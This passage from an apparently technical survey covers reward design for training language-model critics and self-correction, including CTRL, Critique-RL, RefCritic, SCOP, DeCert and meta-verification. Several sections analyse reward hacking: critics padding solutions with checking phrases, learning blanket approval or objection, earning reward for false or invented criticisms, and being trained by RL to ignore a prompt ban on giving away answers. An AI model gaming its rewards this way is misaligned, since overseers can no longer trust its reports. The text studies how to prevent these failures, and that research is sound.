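where the second term compares the step with the step of the same number in other solutions to the problem. A wrong step in a successful solution can thus earn less than the right steps around it. The comparison is crude, since step 3 may do different work in different solutions. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of decisions about whether an item applied, and on 80.7% of decisions about which step it concerned.

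Scoring each step gave an average accuracy of 72.5% on six mathematics sets, compared with 69.0% when the same kind of rubric gave one score to the whole solution. Visible checking earned credit under the whole-solution score, so the model filled its solutions with it, using an average of 25 self-correction phrases on problems from the AIME 2025 competition, up from 0.9 before training. It looped in 48.1% of its attempts, and these were right less than half as often as the others. Scoring by step reduced looping to 26.5% of attempts. The share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong step also rose, from 34.5% to 46.7%, but the samples were small (10 of 29 solutions and 14 of 30).

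Later corrections cause a related problem for process reward models, which score individual steps. A common way to label their training data is to have a model continue a solution several times from a given step, and to label the step right if any continuation reaches the right answer. In the remainder problem, the model might continue from the false claim that 192 leaves remainder 1, correct it, and finish with the right answer, 3. The false claim would then be labeled right.

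In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a judging model to check whether a later step in a continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If it did, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both wrote and judged the continuations, agreement with human labels rose from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.69. A process reward model trained on the new labels scored 44.3 on a test of finding wrong steps, up from 30.4. Further rounds of relabelling based on the model's own confidence raised the score to 57.4.

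### Penalising a model for leaving a right answer

A chain can also reach the right answer and then move away from it. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, call this answer drift, and their method, DASH, penalises it without a judge. DASH splits each chain where the model commits to an answer, then gives each passage a positive advantage if it leads to a right answer and a negative one if it leads to a wrong answer. The negative advantage grows with the passage's length. Each repeated confirmation of a right answer earns less than the last.

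Suppose a chain on the remainder problem gives 1, then 3, then 5. GRPO penalises the whole chain equally because the final answer is wrong. DASH rewards the passage from 1 to 3 and penalises the passage from 3 to 5.

The gains in accuracy are modest. On a 4-billion-parameter model, DASH raised average accuracy on four sets of math problems from 57.0% to 57.5% when added to GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% when added to Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes a length bias. On AIME 2025, where the researchers found the most changes from right answers to wrong ones, adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. On two other models, DASH improved on GRPO by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

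### Finer rewards and judgements of content

These methods all give more precise credit than a single score for the final answer, but only some of them involve reading the reasoning:

| Method | Basis for the reward or label | Judges the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Whether the first and revised answers are right | No |
| ReCrit | Which of the four transitions occurred | No |
| DASH | Whether each answer within a chain is right | No |
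| Step-wise rubric rewards | The final answer, plus a model's judgement of each step | Yes |
| Relabelling of corrected steps | Final answers, plus a model's judgement of whether a later step corrected this one | In part |

SCoRe, ReCrit and DASH assign outcome rewards at a finer level. Checking answers against a key is easy and hard to game, but like any outcome reward, these rewards don't depend on the reasons given. In the DASH example, the passage from 1 to 3 would get the same reward even if it contained only the false objection "n+2 should be 5" and a fresh calculation.

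The other two methods evaluate content, but only the steps of a solution, not the reasons for revising it. A rubric would penalise that false objection only if it matched one of the listed mistakes. The relabelling method would detect that a later step had replaced the remainder of 1, whether or not the chain correctly explained why 1 was wrong.

Training models on good explanations of errors has had little effect so far. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trained seven models to flag a wrong step and replace it with a right one. In a second version of the training data, GPT-4o added an explanation of what was wrong with the step. The explanations raised accuracy by an average of only about 0.3 points across the seven models. Both versions already contained the corrected step, so the models could learn to fix a step without learning why it was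 wrong.

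## Rewarding a critic by the answers that follow its feedback

Researchers can also train the critic separately and leave the reviser unchanged. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised answer y1 is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write V(c) for the chance that the reviser produces a right answer after reading c. Training then raises

objective = sum over critiques of P(critic writes c) × V(c)

averaged over many questions and first answers. Nobody has to judge the critique itself. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* calls this a proxy task, because measuring a critique's helpfulness directly is difficult.

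### Noise and bias

A single revision gives a poor estimate of V(c). Suppose the reviser succeeds 60% of the time after an empty critique and 80% of the time after a useful one. With one revision each, the useful critique scores higher only if its revision is right and the other is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. It scores lower 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time, and the two tie in the remaining 56% of cases. Scoring each critique by the share of right answers among several revisions reduces this noise:

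| Revisions per critique | Useful critique scores higher | Tie | Useful critique scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 8 | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| 32 | 95% | 2% | 3% |

Eight revisions break most of the ties, but the wrong critique still wins as often as before. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) estimates a critique's value from five revisions and lists as a limitation that five may be too few.

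Noise slows training but averages out over many critiques. Bias remains because the reward measures V(c), which can be high even if the critique is false. In the remainder problem, the false critique "n+2 should be 5" might prompt the reviser to recompute everything and so raise its success rate from 60% to 80%. That critique would then earn the same average reward as a true diagnosis with the same effect. "The answer is 3" might raise the rate to nearly 100% and earn more than either. Sampling a thousand revisions per critique would only measure these rates more precisely.

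*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses a weak model's critiques to train a stronger one, warns that a check on the revised answer may let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. It therefore keeps a critique only if the critique also passes a rubric for relevance and usefulness. The rubric matters to someone who will read the critique and act on it, but someone who only wants right answers may not need it, since V(c) is then the right thing to maximise.

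### CTRL: critics for computer programs

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* introduces CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), which uses this objective almost unchanged. The critic and the reviser both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the loop stops when the verdict is "correct". The critic receives a reward only if the revised program passes every test.

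The untrained model wrote few critiques that led to successful revisions, so the researchers first built better examples from test results. They tested each draft program and gave the critic a hint based on the outcome. If the program passed every test, they suggested brief praise. If it failed every test, they suggested asking for a fresh start. For a partial failure, they provided an input with the expected and actual outputs, and for a crash, they provided the faulty code and the error message. The critic used the hint to write a critique that didn't mention it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to write such critiques without the hint.

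The researchers then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, using GRPO with eight critiques per program and one revision per critique. They had first tried PPO, but the model it uses to predict rewards was unstable. They suggest that a critique's quality depends on its accuracy, completeness and constructiveness together, which makes it hard to learn which part earned the reward.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, as percentages of all programs.

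| Feedback to the reviser | Pass rate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Untrained critic (self-critique) | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after fine-tuning only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
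| The same critic, two rounds | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

After training, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. Fine-tuning alone improved the critic's verdicts, raising the average F1 score from 61.2 to 68.6, but the pass rate was no higher than with self-critique. The fine-tuned critic helped the reviser fix more wrong programs but also led it to break more correct ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the pass rate by 3.4 points but the F1 score only to 69.1, so better verdicts probably explain little of that gain.

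Later rounds added less to the pass rate than the first. If the first-round rates had stayed the same, the two-state chain described earlier would give 15.0% after two rounds and 17.8% after three. The actual pass rates were lower, presumably because the easiest faults disappeared first.

The trained critic also helped a stronger reviser on CodeContests. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, CTRL's critiques raised the pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.4%) than with those from the trained one (33.4%). The trained critic made almost no difference on the easier problems of MBPP+.

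CTRL's critiques led to larger rewrites than self-critique did. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised using CTRL's critiques timed out, up from 10.5% of the original programs. One of the paper's sample critiques may show why. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft counts each kind correctly and adds the totals, so it counts substrings that meet both conditions twice. The critique mentions this overlap but also wrongly claims that the draft skips some substrings. It then recommends checking every substring one by one, which is slower but gives the right count. If the reviser followed this advice, the critic would receive its full reward despite the false claim.

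The study did not test generic or shuffled critiques, so some of the gain could come from advice that would suit many failed programs, such as starting again.

### Critique-RL: over-cautious and over-aggressive critics

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding a critic only by results can give it a blanket habit of approving answers or objecting to them. They first trained a reviser to follow critiques and then froze it. Next, they trained critics on GSM8K with three different rewards. With R(y) equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards were:

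- r_refine = R(y1)
- r_Δ = R(y1) − R(y0)
- r_correction = 1.0 if the answer goes from wrong to right, 0.2 if it stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

| Transition | r_refine | r_Δ | r_correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics trained with r_refine or r_Δ became over-cautious. They protected right answers but also encouraged the reviser to leave wrong ones alone. The critic trained with r_correction became over-aggressive. It helped fix more errors but made the reviser more likely to change right answers to wrong ones. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because all three rewards depend on the reviser's answers and none directly measures whether the critic's verdict is correct. During training, each critic got better at judging either right answers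 or wrong ones, and worse at the other kind.

A small calculation shows why the rewards push in these directions. The first two differ only by R(y0), which the critic can't change, so for any given first answer they favour the same critiques. Now take a critic that can't tell whether y0 is right. Let q be the chance that it is right, k the chance that a right answer survives an objection, and f the chance that an objection leads to a wrong answer being fixed. If the reviser leaves approved answers alone, objecting pays under r_refine or r_Δ when

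(1 − q) × f > q × (1 − k)

Under r_correction, losing a right answer costs only 0.2, so objecting pays when

(1 − q) × f > 0.2 × q × (1 − k)

On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model's first answers were right 66% of the time. If f is 0.2 and k is 0.7, the left side is 0.068, while the right side is 0.198 in the first condition and 0.040 in the second. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones therefore does best by approving everything under r_refine or r_Δ and by objecting to everything under r_correction. A critic that could tell them apart would earn more under all three rewards, but a blanket policy is easier to learn.

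Critique-RL's remedy has two stages. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on y0 is right and 0 otherwise, and the reviser plays no part. In Stage II, the critic maximises

R(y1) + β1 × verdict reward − β2 × distance from the Stage I critic

where the distance is a KL penalty. This rewards helpful feedback while discouraging the critic from losing its ability to judge. (The paper gives β1 as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.)

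The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B as both critic and reviser on three sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage of revised answers that were correct, then the percentage of verdicts that were correct. The researchers applied CTRL to mathematics themselves to get the results in its row.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 36.9 / – | 66.0 / – | 50.0 / – |
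| Fine-tuned | 44.2 / 66.5 | 69.1 / 76.3 | 46.5 / 62.0 |
| CTRL | 46.1 / 69.3 | 70.6 / 76.7 | 53.5 / 62.2 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 / 82.8 | 75.9 / 87.4 | 56.7 / 69.9 |

Critique-RL improved verdicts far more than it improved revisions. On MATH, its verdicts were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than CTRL's, but its revised answers were only 2.5 points more accurate. Stage I raised verdict accuracy on MATH from 66.5% to 78.7%, but revision accuracy only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Stage II then raised revision accuracy by another 2.7 points.

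Leaving out parts of the method lowered accuracy modestly. Skipping Stage I reduced it by 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, and removing the verdict reward and the penalty from Stage II reduced it by 1.3 and 3.2. The AQuA results are less convincing because the set has only 254 questions. Replacing r_refine with r_Δ in Stage II should train nearly the same critic, yet it also lowered AQuA accuracy by 2.8 points, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

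A further test shows that the gain from revision can depend little on whether the critic's verdicts are right. The researchers paired 7-billion-parameter critics with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as reviser. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, 21.6% of the first answers were right. Revision with the fine-tuned critic raised this to 29.8%, although only 24.4% of that critic's verdicts were right. A critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.6% of the time, so the fine-tuned critic probably approved nearly all of them. If so, most of the gain came from the second attempt itself. Critique-RL doubled the share of right verdicts to 51.1%, but accuracy after revision rose only to 30.4%.

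Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o assess 600 of the trained critic's critiques using the reference solutions. GPT-4o judged the critic's verdict correct in 96.2% of them and rated 93.3% as high quality. This is good evidence that the critic was not mostly producing false critiques. However, the sample included only critiques that preceded a successful correction, and the reviser might have succeeded without the critique. The check also didn't include critiques from before training, so it can't show whether the reward improved them.

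### RefCritic and SCOP: several revisions per critique

Two other methods reduce noise by having the reviser answer several times after each critique. Both also reward the verdict. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, use

reward = verdict reward + λ × share of right revisions

where the verdict reward is 1 or 0. The reviser writes eight revisions, and the second term counts only if y0 is wrong and the critic said so. Objecting to a right answer therefore earns nothing, even if every revision turns out right. To save computation, the researchers set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps and to 1 for the next 300.

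They too found that fine-tuning improved verdicts without improving revisions. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's share of right verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision only from 14.5% to 15.0%. They also found that many right verdicts rested on flawed or superficial reasoning, and that the feedback was often vague or just restated the problem. The 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks, because only 14.4% of the model's first answers were right, so a critic that rejected every answer in a typical sample would be right about 86% of the time.

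The study separates the effect of the revision reward from that of longer training. One critic received only the verdict reward throughout, and another also received the revision reward in the second phase. Accuracy after revision is given in per cent.

| Critic, based on Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward, first phase only | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
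| Verdict reward, both phases | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Revision reward added in the second phase | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points beyond the gains from further training on verdicts, but most of the improvement over fine-tuning came from the verdict reward. A critic can evidently learn to give more useful feedback without any reward for revisions, perhaps because judging a hard solution correctly often requires finding the fault. The average length of this critic's output also grew during training, from about 500 tokens to 3,500. With a stronger base model, adding the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.2 points but slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

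SCOP, the method of Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, has one model answer, criticise and revise, and trains it in all three roles. A critique earns

reward = m ÷ n + h

where m is the number of right answers among n revisions. The paper calls h a penalty for hallucination, but its appendix defines hallucination as faulting a right answer or missing the errors in a wrong one. In effect, h rewards the verdict. It worked best when it was +1 for an acceptable critique and −1 for a hallucinated one. With those values, a right verdict followed only by failed revisions earns 1, while a wrong verdict followed only by successful ones earns 0.

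With the same total number of revisions, SCOP gave better results using 16 critiques with four revisions per critique than using four critiques with 16. For a model based on DeepSeek-Math, average accuracy over four mathematics sets was 70.4% rather than 69.7%, and for one based on Qwen2.5 it was 81.1% rather than 78.3%. This fits the distinction between noise and bias. Training averages out much of the noise in individual rewards, so comparing more critiques can be worth more than scoring each one precisely.

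SCOP changes the critic and the reviser together, so its gains don't show how much the critiques contributed. With Qwen2.5, revision raised the trained model's accuracy from 71.3% to 76.6%, but training had also covered answering and revising.

The verdict rewards in RefCritic and SCOP penalise a false alarm even when the revision succeeds, but they don't penalise a false reason. For example, the critique "n+2 should be 5" gives a false reason for rejecting a wrong answer, yet it earns the full verdict reward in both methods and a further reward for every revision that gives 3.

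### ProCrit: rewarding only visible improvement

In *ProCrit*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine an image with text. The outcome reward is +1 if the revision corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a correct answer wrong and 0 otherwise. They intended the zero to keep the critic from learning generic or unnecessary feedback. A separate reward encourages the critic to score correct drafts high and wrong ones low.

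The outcome reward is the same as r_Δ. A reward of 0 can still reinforce a critique, because GRPO compares critiques of the same draft. If the draft is correct and one critique in the group leads the reviser to make it wrong, that critique gets −1, and a bland "this looks fine" that gets 0 has a positive advantage. Within each group, the outcome reward favours the same critiques as a reward of 1 for every correct revision.

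The critic's feedback improved the F1 score for detecting sarcasm on two of three test sets:

| Test set | Draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| MMSD2.0 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| MMSD | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| redEval (posts from a different site) | 84.8 | 83.7 |

Removing the outcome reward lowered the score after revision by 0.5 points on MMSD2.0 and 1.3 on MMSD. Removing the reward for accurate scores lowered it by 0.9 and 1.1. A second attempt without any feedback scored 75.9 on MMSD2.0, well below the draft. This result may overstate the value of the critiques, because the reviser had been trained with feedback. A fairer comparison is with a critic that had only been fine-tuned, which reached 81.5.

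| Method | Outcome reward for a critique | Revisions per critique | Also rewards the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 1 if the revised program passes all tests | 1 | No |
| Critique-RL, Stage II | 1 if the revised answer is right | 1 | Yes |
| RefCritic | Share of right revisions, if the critic rightly rejected y0 | 8 | Yes |
| SCOP | Share of right revisions | 8 in the main setting | Yes |
| ProCrit | +1 for a fix, −1 for damage, 0 otherwise | 1 | Yes, through a score |

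### Critiques that give away the answer

All five rewards can encourage the critic to give away the answer, as in case E. If the critic solves the problem with probability s and the reviser copies its answer, the revision is right with probability s. Whenever s exceeds the reviser's success rate after an explanation, training favours giving the answer, and the critic becomes a second solver.

Some prompts forbid the critic from giving away the answer. CTRL's critic prompt rules out "direct solutions". RefCritic's tells the critic not to solve the problem itself and ends with "Do not expose any answer!" ProCrit's prompt has no such ban. But a critic that ignores the instruction gets the same reward if the revision succeeds, so reinforcement learning can train it to disregard the instruction. Tang and colleagues also used rules to remove critiques that risked revealing the solution, but they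 applied them to the fine-tuning examples, before the reinforcement learning stage in which revealing answers could increase the reward. Neither the CTRL nor the RefCritic paper reports how often the trained critic gave the answer away.

It is also hard to say when a critique gives away the solution. One of CTRL's sample critiques concerns a puzzle about numbers in a circle, where each neighbouring pair is labelled as equal or different and the program must decide whether the labels are consistent. The critique contains no code, but it names a suitable data structure and lists the steps for using it, from grouping the equal numbers to checking for conflicts. Much of the remaining work is turning those steps into code.

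Research on tutoring systems treats such help more strictly. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) uses a model as a judge of whether the tutor revealed the final answer or solved key steps without involving the student. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), the tutor's reward depends on how much the student improves:

gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

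(If the student gets worse, the gain is just the difference between the two rates.) The tutor must also make no false claims and must not hand over the solution, either word for word or by leaving only trivial work. A model judges both conditions from the conversation. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, this penalizes the tutor for handing over the answer.

A tutor should withhold the answer because the student has to solve the next problem alone. That reason doesn't apply to a reviser that only has to correct one answer, and forbidding the critic to reveal the answer can exclude the best critique. In case A of the remainder problem, the accurate diagnosis is "192 is 27 × 7 + 3", which contains the answer. A critic that could not reveal it would have to say something like "check the last division". Similarly, the clearest criticism of one faulty line in a program is often the corrected line.

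Giving the answer is legitimate help when the goal is a right result and the critic is more likely to be right than the reviser, for example when a strong model reviews a weaker one's work. The revised answers then need to be compared with the critic's own. If the critic's are as accurate, asking it directly would be simpler. In that case, the reward is evidence that the critic can solve problems, but not that it can find faults. A person without an answer key also gains little from "the answer is 3", because it includes no reasoning to check. They could verify a statement such as "192 is 27 × 7 + 3".

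A ban on revealing the answer can't work on yes-or-no tasks. ProCrit's reviser decides whether a post is sarcastic, so any critique that convinces it that its first answer was wrong also reveals the right one.

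## Judging whether the criticism is true

Critique-RL and similar methods reward correct verdicts and correct revisions without checking whether the critic's reasons are true. A person, a model or a fixed rule would have to check the reasons before true ones could be rewarded, and any of these checkers can also make mistakes.

### Why a right verdict is weak evidence

Suppose a critic works out the right verdict half of the time and guesses the rest of the time. With only two possible verdicts, half of its guesses are right. Its verdicts are then right 75% of the time, and a third of those right verdicts are guesses. If it had to name one of 1,000 equally likely numbers instead, only about one right answer in 1,000 would be a guess. For a critic that works out the answer with probability k and otherwise guesses among m options,

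share of right verdicts that are guesses = (1 − k) ÷ (1 − k + m × k)

A real critic may rely on a clue such as tidy formatting, which often accompanies good work. It will then be right more often than a guesser, but even more of its correct verdicts will rest on poor reasons.

People who train models on mathematics often avoid the problem by removing true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or by rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer. Neither method works for a model that compares two responses, because its task is to choose between them.

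Wang and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the right response in such comparisons, 26.10% of its critiques were flawed. The figure was 44.24% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on verdicts alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared every critique, including its own, with the human expert's. When a model preferred the wrong response, its critique almost never matched the expert's.

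*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models reaching the same verdict for different reasons. A user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, telling people to play in advance to relieve stress. Response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. Response B left out the idea of playing in advance. The human expert preferred B and cited these four points. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and cited three of them. The smaller o3-mini chose B too but cited none of them, instead praising the emoji and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

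The same study scored 19 models by the share of human reasons that appeared among each model's top five. Even the best models recovered only about 40%. Missing the other 60% doesn't show that the models' own reasons were false, since a model can overlook an expert's reason and still give a valid one.

A critic that is seldom right can also look good if its reasons are checked only when its verdict is right. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven models compared pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error. On a hard subset, GPT-4o-mini gave a supporting reason for 75% of its right verdicts, but its verdict and reason were both right in only 20.3% of all cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 85.7% and 76.9%. The share of right verdicts with a supporting reason ranged from 44.4% to 91.7% across the models, but the samples were so small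 that the 95% interval for the lowest figure runs from 11% to 78%.

### Scoring a critique claim by claim

An early method for checking reasons is MetaCritique, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Critique of Critique*. It splits a critique into the smallest statements that make sense by themselves, then computes two scores:

precision = true claims in the critique ÷ all claims in the critique

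recall = points of a reference critique that the critique covers ÷ all points of the reference

An F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the remainder problem, a reference critique might make two points, that the answer is wrong and that 192 leaves remainder 3. Four possible critiques would then score as follows:

| Critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
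| The answer is wrong; 192 leaves remainder 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer is wrong; 192 leaves remainder 3; n+2 should be 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The answer is wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The answer is wrong; n+2 should be 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The false diagnosis now scores below the true one. Scoring only the verdict or the revised answer could not produce this ranking. But every claim counts equally, so a critique that adds a misleading claim to a true diagnosis scores higher than a bare verdict, even though a reviser that follows the misleading claim might have done better with the verdict alone.

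GPT-4 wrote the references, split the critiques and judged the claims. Its judgements agreed with human labels on 85% to 89% of claims, about as often as another person's did on a sample of 100. The judge's ability to answer the question affected its accuracy. When GPT-4 answered the question and judged the claim in one step, instead of writing a reference answer first, its accuracy on claims from model-written critiques fell from 88.0% to 81.5%. All the answers in this test contained mistakes, so the test didn't measure how well the method detects false criticism of correct answers.

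### Asking a model whether a critique is sound

A simpler method is to show a model the critique and ask whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. They compared it with two methods that use a human critique of the same responses. One measures how many of the human's points the model's critique covers. The other computes an F1 score using only core arguments, which are those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. The table shows how often each method agreed with the hand labels.

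| Judge | Asked directly | Share of all human points covered | F1 on core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

When asked directly whether each critique was true, the two smaller models did worse than a judge could do by giving every critique the same verdict. One of the two strategies, approving all 49 or rejecting all 49, must get at least 25 right, while GPT-5 mini got 24 and GPT-4o mini got 13. With a human critique to compare against, GPT-5 mini got 42 right. Matching two texts is evidently much easier for a model than judging whether a criticism is true.

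The sample is small, so even Gemini's result on core arguments, 45 right out of 49, is compatible with a true accuracy between about 80% and 98%. The comparison may also favour the human critiques. If the researchers had read those critiques before labelling the model's, their labels would tend to agree with the human ones. And the direct question was only whether the critique was accurate, so a judge could reasonably approve a true but trivial complaint that the researchers considered flawed.

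### Paying for the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then used this comparison as a training reward. GPT-5 mini compares the core arguments of the two critiques, and R_process is 1 if their F1 score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The critic's reward is

- −1 if its output has the wrong format
- 0 if its verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × R_process if its verdict is right

where λ is between 0 and 1. A good critique therefore adds to the reward only when the verdict is right, and a right verdict with a flawed critique still earns 1.

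The bonus has the most influence when all the verdicts in a group are right. With a reward for the verdict alone, every critique in such a group earns 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. If four of eight critiques also earn the bonus λ, the average reward is 1 + λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2, so the four sound critiques get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. This holds for any positive λ, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size of λ matters only in groups that also contain a wrong verdict or a badly formatted output.

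Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the training data came with one. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the question, the two responses and the critic's text. It learns from the comparisons with human critiques, and its prediction affects only the bonus for a right verdict. MetaRM has to keep learning because the critic's writing changes during training, and a version frozen at the start became steadily less accurate.

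When only half of the data kept its human critiques, the continually updated MetaRM worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed did worse than giving no bonus. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals, since equally good critiques received different rewards depending on which half they came from.

The bonus improved verdicts as well as reasons. Across seven tests, a 7-billion-parameter critic chose the better response 63.4% of the time with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more useful for correcting answers. The researchers gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to change only what the critique mentioned. On the programming test HumanEval+, 87.2% of the edited answers were right, compared with 82.3%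 after critiques from a critic trained on verdicts alone. On MATH500, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

The critic also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the critic trained on verdicts. Words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. Harsher and more varied wording is consistent with more specific criticism, but a critic could learn to write that way without becoming more truthful.

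Researchers disagree about whether to reward a model for sound reasons when its verdict is wrong. When Wang and colleagues did so, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, found a disadvantage in withholding this reward. Their model decides whether an image fits a description and, if it doesn't, marks the faulty region. If marking the region is rewarded only after a right verdict, a model whose verdicts are often wrong gets little feedback on its marking. The researchers therefore used the images with known faults for a separate task, which rewarded the model only for finding the faulty region. This raised accuracy on a test of image checking from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another.

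These small effects don't necessarily conflict. In the first study, a critic could earn the bonus for reasons that did not lead to its verdict, which weakens the connection between reasons and verdict. The separate image task has no verdict to contradict.

### Reasons that differ from the human's

Besides rejecting valid reasons that the human didn't think of, a comparison with a human critique can approve one that resembles the human's but makes an unsupported claim. *R-Align* (2026) has this limitation too, because its judge checks whether a critique captures the core reasoning of a reference. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, instead propose a method called DeCert, which needs the right verdict but no reference critique. It scores three properties of a critique:

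- **Soundness:** whether the text under review supports each claim, and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage:** whether the critique addresses the important differences between the responses. A model lists these differences without seeing the critique.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if everything the critique left out favours the other response.

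The third property has an exact definition. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and style a weight of 0.4, and a critique establishes that response A is fully better on accuracy but doesn't mention style. In the worst case, B is fully better on style, and A's margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The score is

decision support = (1 + worst-case margin) ÷ 2

which here is 0.6. If the weights were reversed, the margin would be −0.2 and the score 0.4, because style alone could overturn the verdict.

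The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one bad score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63. Training then teaches the model to prefer the better critique in each pair. A critique with a right verdict always ranks above one with a wrong verdict, but in about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs both verdicts are right and only the reasons differ.

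Qwen3-8B chose the better of two responses more often when trained with DeCert than when trained on verdicts from the same data. Its accuracy was 76.2% instead of 73.5% on RM-Bench, and 52.0% instead of 48.3% on JudgeBench, where scores are low partly because a model must choose correctly with the responses shown in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B gained a similar amount. However, DeCert relies on models to extract the claims, check them and list the important differences. If the list omits the decisive fault, a critique that finds it gets no credit for coverage.

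### Meta-verification of proofs

Proofs, which often have no final answer, need this kind of check most. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a verifier reads a proof, describes any faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the first version of the verifier earned

reward = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

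R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that scores it 0 earns the full reward, even if the verifier invented every fault it describes.

The researchers added meta-verification to prevent this. A second model, the meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and grades the analysis. It learned from analyses that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the faults were real and justified the score. Its grade, R_meta, became a third factor:

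reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The table shows what four analyses of a fatally flawed proof would earn, with plausible values for R_meta:

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the real flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the real flaw but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
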